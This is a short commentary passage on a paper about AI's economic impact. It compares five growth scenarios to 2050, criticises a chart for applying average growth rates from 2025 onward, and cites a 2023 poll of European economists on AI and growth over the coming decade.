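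*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares five scenarios for world output per person up to 2050. Two, "intelligence explosion" and "baseline AGI", come from studies that predict very fast growth. Two others, "widespread adoption" and "modest growth", come from studies in which AI adds a few percent to output over a decade. In the fifth, humanity goes extinct. The paper says the forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. It adds that the low estimates cover only models about as capable as GPT-4.

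The chart by O'Neill and his colleagues can mislead readers about growth over the next ten years, because each line applies the average growth rate implied by a study to the whole period from 2025. An economy that grows 2% a year until 2040 and 20% a year from then until 2050 would average about 9% a year over the 25 years. The chart would therefore show it far above the trend by 2036, when its growth would not yet have sped up.

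Economists asked directly about the coming decade have given less extreme answers. In a 2023 Centre for Macroeconomics poll of European economists, cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% said that AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year, and 36% expected no change. Many of the 64% added that they expected a smaller increase than that. The range includes the 5.1% of the early case, but respondents were not asked to assume that AGI would arrive.
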